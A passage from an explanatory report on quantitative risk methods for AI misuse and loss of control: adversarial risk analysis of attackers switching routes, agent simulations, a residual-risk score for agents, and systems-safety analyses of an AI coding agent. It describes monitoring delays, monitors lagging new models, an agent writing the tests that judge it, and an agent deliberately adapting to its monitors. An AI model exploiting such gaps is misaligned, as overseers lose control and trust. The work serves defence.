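In the two-route example, suppose another attempt costs attackers almost nothing on a route they know but $15,000 on the other route. The developer doesn't know what a success is worth to attackers, so it assumes that any value from zero to $1 million is equally likely. A blocked attacker switches if 0.06 times that value exceeds $15,000, which means the value must be above $250,000. This happens in 75 percent of draws. Closing the route then leaves 10.5 successes a year and saves $3 million instead of $12 million.

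Suppose the same money could instead halve the success rate on both routes. A static model predicts 6 successes a year with either safeguard, so it gives the developer no reason to prefer one. Halving both rates is clearly better once the model includes the attackers' decision, because attackers then have no reason to switch routes and succeed at most 6 times a year.

The answer depends on the assumed range. If a success is worth at most $500,000 to attackers, only half of them switch, and closing the route leaves 9 successes. Attackers may not calculate like this at all. Banks and colleagues call doubt about how an opponent decides "concept uncertainty" and treat it as a separate kind of uncertainty. An analyst can give a probability to each way of deciding, which is an advantage over classical game theory, where both sides are typically assumed to know each other's aims and beliefs. Banks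 and colleagues also find that game theory tends to lead to expensive defences, because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing.

The method needs more inputs the more deeply the attacker reasons about the defender. For an attacker who doesn't reason about the defender, an analyst needs three sets of quantities: the defender's values, the outcome probabilities and the attacker's likely choices. If the attacker has to guess a defence they can't see, the analyst replaces the likely choices with the attacker's values, beliefs about outcomes and beliefs about the defender, for a total of five sets. If the attacker's guesses also depend on what they think the defender expects, the analyst needs seven. With three safeguards, four attacks and two outcomes, the attacker's values alone have 24 entries, each a distribution instead of a number. Fortunately, experiments suggest that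 people rarely reason more than two levels deep.

Banks and colleagues list applications of adversarial risk analysis to convoy routes, piracy and protection against drones. Cybersecurity is the application closest to AI misuse. *Insider threat modeling* applies the approach to attacks from within an organisation, and *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) uses it to choose a combination of security measures and insurance. The 2019 paper's diagram treats accidental damage as a chance event and an attack as the attacker's decision, so one model covers both. An AI developer could use the same distinction directly, but would find it harder to estimate how much unknown attackers would value a successful attack.

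### Simulating many attackers

The calculation above covers one decision at one moment. Real attackers find out about a new route at different times and learn from each other. Agent-based simulation models each attacker separately. The analyst specifies the types of attacker and defender, what each can observe, and the rules by which each acts and learns, then runs the model forward in small time steps. Repeated runs produce a range of possible histories, which show how quickly a safeguard might lose its effect.

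Suppose that twenty groups make ten attempts a year each, and ten of them lose their route when the developer closes it. Each blocked group has a 20 percent chance every month of learning the other route. If the groups work alone, the expected number of successes is 9.7 in the first year and 11.8 in the second. The safeguard looks moderately successful at its first annual review, but most of its benefit is already gone by then. If one group's discovery immediately reaches all the others, the blocked groups are delayed by little more than a month on average, and the expected number of successes in the first year rises to 11.4.

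Whether attackers share what they learn matters a good deal here, and an analyst can model that far more easily in a simulation than in a tree. A simulation can also include feedback loops, which ordinary Bayesian networks do not allow.

The weakness of agent-based models is that very different rules can produce the same totals. The model would also produce 9.7 successes if 61 percent of the blocked attackers switched at once and the rest gave up for good. The two sets of rules give different totals for the second year (11.8 and 9.7 successes), so an analyst who fits the rules to one year of data may predict the next one badly. Every extra rule also adds parameters, and there are few records of individual attackers misusing AI from which to estimate them. Agent-based models are probably most useful for finding out which behaviour would make a safeguard fail, so that investigators know what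 to look for.

### A residual-risk score for AI agents

A framework from July 2026 concerns AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human approval, and estimates the risk that remains after an operator has added safeguards. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, start by tracing how a fault spreads. They divide a system into seven layers, including sensors, data, computation and timing, and allow five kinds of failure in each, such as corruption or delay. A path might run from a corrupted record through a wrong decision and a late review to a mistake in a customer's loan. Each path gets a score:

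R = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K

F is the frequency of the threat, Rᵢ is how reachable the path is, E is how easy it is to exploit, S is the severity of the final harm, and A is how much the effects spread along the way. K is the effectiveness of the safeguards, defined as the probability of catastrophe within a set time without them divided by the probability with them.

The best idea in the framework is to calculate K instead of asking somebody to rate the safeguards. Karim and colleagues use a Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, at rates that depend on the safeguards. In a simplified version, the compromised state can lead only to catastrophe, at rate h, or containment, at rate c, so the eventual chance of catastrophe is h / (h + c). This is 50 percent if the two rates are equal. Doubling c reduces it to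 33 percent, so K is 1.5.

| Simulated case | Catastrophe without safeguards | With safeguards | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | 77% | 51% | 1.53 | 2.56 million |
| Financial agent | 30% | 22% | 1.34 | 0.97 million |

The probabilities apply to the first 0.75 seconds after a simulated fault. In 5,000 simulated runs, the robot's score averaged 2.55 million and exceeded 6.8 million in one run in twenty. Weakening one safeguard at a time showed that the robot depended most on fast response and detection, while the financial agent depended most on detection.

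These results demonstrate the calculation but don't estimate real risk, because the inputs are assigned values and the scores have no unit. Karim and colleagues accept that the scores are useful only for comparison. Even in comparisons, K needs careful interpretation, because a safeguard that reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 40 percent has the same K, 2, as one that reduces it from 2 to 1 percent. The other terms have to account for the difference.

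When attackers adapt, the main limitation is that F is a fixed input. If the developer closes one of the two routes in the example, that path's score falls to zero and the other's stays the same. The total halves, as in the static model, even if every attacker has switched to the other route. An analyst could fix this by using an adversarial risk analysis to recalculate F for each set of safeguards.

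### Harm without a broken part

Every path in that framework begins with a failure. Serious accidents can also happen when every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. Safety engineers have developed methods for such cases, and two of these methods have been tried on AI developers.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what, with instructions running down and feedback running up. For each instruction, the analyst considers what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was harmful, gave it too early or too late, or applied it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out why a competent controller might do any of these things.

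Analysts use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to find problems that arise from ordinary variation in how work is done. They describe the work as a set of functions and record up to six aspects of each: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The output of one function may be the input or control of another, so small deviations can combine even though each is acceptable by itself.

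*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI coding agent. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. The paper reconstructs the company from public documents and assumes it already has reasonable safeguards, including restricted access, automated monitoring and human review of code.

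Carlucci and colleagues also applied a third, related method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which checks whether a plan for controlling a system is complete. In place of a plan, they used companies' published safety frameworks, system cards and the relevant laws. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Public documents described technical controls in some detail but often didn't name anyone responsible for the decisions behind them. The documents named no one to keep access policies up to date, assess catastrophic risk, report incidents, or pause and restrict the AI system. One role had the authority to expand the system's use before an audit, but no role had matching authority to reduce it. They note that companies may have assigned these duties internally without publishing this.

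One of the eight hazards identified using STPA was that safeguards no longer match what the AI model can do. Slow feedback can lead to this hazard by causing the oversight team to order a shutdown too late. The monitor may have worked and the team may have decided correctly, but the warning waited in a queue or approval took too long. The published monitoring delay was 30 minutes, which is a long time for an agent that can change code in seconds.

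FRAM produced four ways in which a sound set of safeguards could gradually get worse:

- The team that sets policy controls the agent's permissions, the review rules and the monitor's alert levels. Under pressure to work faster, it may relax all of them a little at a time.
- A new AI model arrives overnight, but the monitor is still calibrated to the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the code and tests that the company later uses to judge the agent's work, so any bias in its work becomes part of the standard.
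- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

None of these requires a mistake that an incident report would record. They are only hypotheses, because FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers give auditors figures that would show drift, such as the time from alert to intervention, the volume of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

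FRAM also assumes that people and machines perform as well as they can under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an AI agent that deliberately adapts to its monitors. Adversarial risk analysis would suit that case, with the agent as the opponent, but the analyst would have to assign a probability distribution to the agent's aims, which is at least as hard as assigning one to a criminal's.

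### From hazards to probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank their findings or estimate how likely they are, because the public record contains no operating data and numbers would suggest false precision. That is fair for outsiders, but a developer with 50 gaps to close still has to decide which to close first, and a regulator with a limit on yearly risk can't use a list of hazards to check whether that limit is met.

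They also doubt that loss of control can be modelled quantitatively at all, since there is no standard way to divide it into steps and no catastrophic case has occurred. This seems too pessimistic, because their own scenarios divide it into steps, and those steps can supply branches missing from a risk model. Section 3 showed how much a missing branch can distort an estimate.

An event tree can understate risk if it ignores late shutdowns. Suppose a monitor detects 90 percent of dangerous actions and the tree counts every detection as a success. The tree then predicts that 10 percent of dangerous actions lead to harm. STPA adds a branch for whether the shutdown comes in time. If harm takes an hour on average, with the same chance at every moment, and the alert takes 30 minutes and the approval another 30, harm comes first in 63 percent of detected cases. In total, 67 percent of dangerous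 actions then lead to harm. Cutting the approval time to 5 minutes reduces the total to 50 percent, while a perfect monitor with the old approval time would reduce it only to 63 percent. If a new AI model works twice as fast, the total with the original monitor and delays rises to 88 percent, even though no safeguard has changed.

The model should include gradual drift as a common cause of safeguard failures. Suppose four safeguards each miss 20 percent of dangerous actions, independently of each other. Then 0.16 percent of those actions get past all four. If relaxed policies raise each miss rate to 30 percent, 0.81 percent get past. A reviewer who looked at only one safeguard would see its miss rate rise by half, but the share of actions that get past all four would have risen about fivefold. The analyst can add a node for how strict the company's policies are, with arrows to all four safeguards,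 and update it from the figures that Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report.

The list of branches depends on who draws it up. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. They used language models to suggest scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. They also discarded two of their initial FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

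A developer can make some use of this disagreement by having two teams do the analysis separately. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 30. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about five that neither team found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. Since both teams are likely to notice the obvious ones, the true number missing is probably higher than five.
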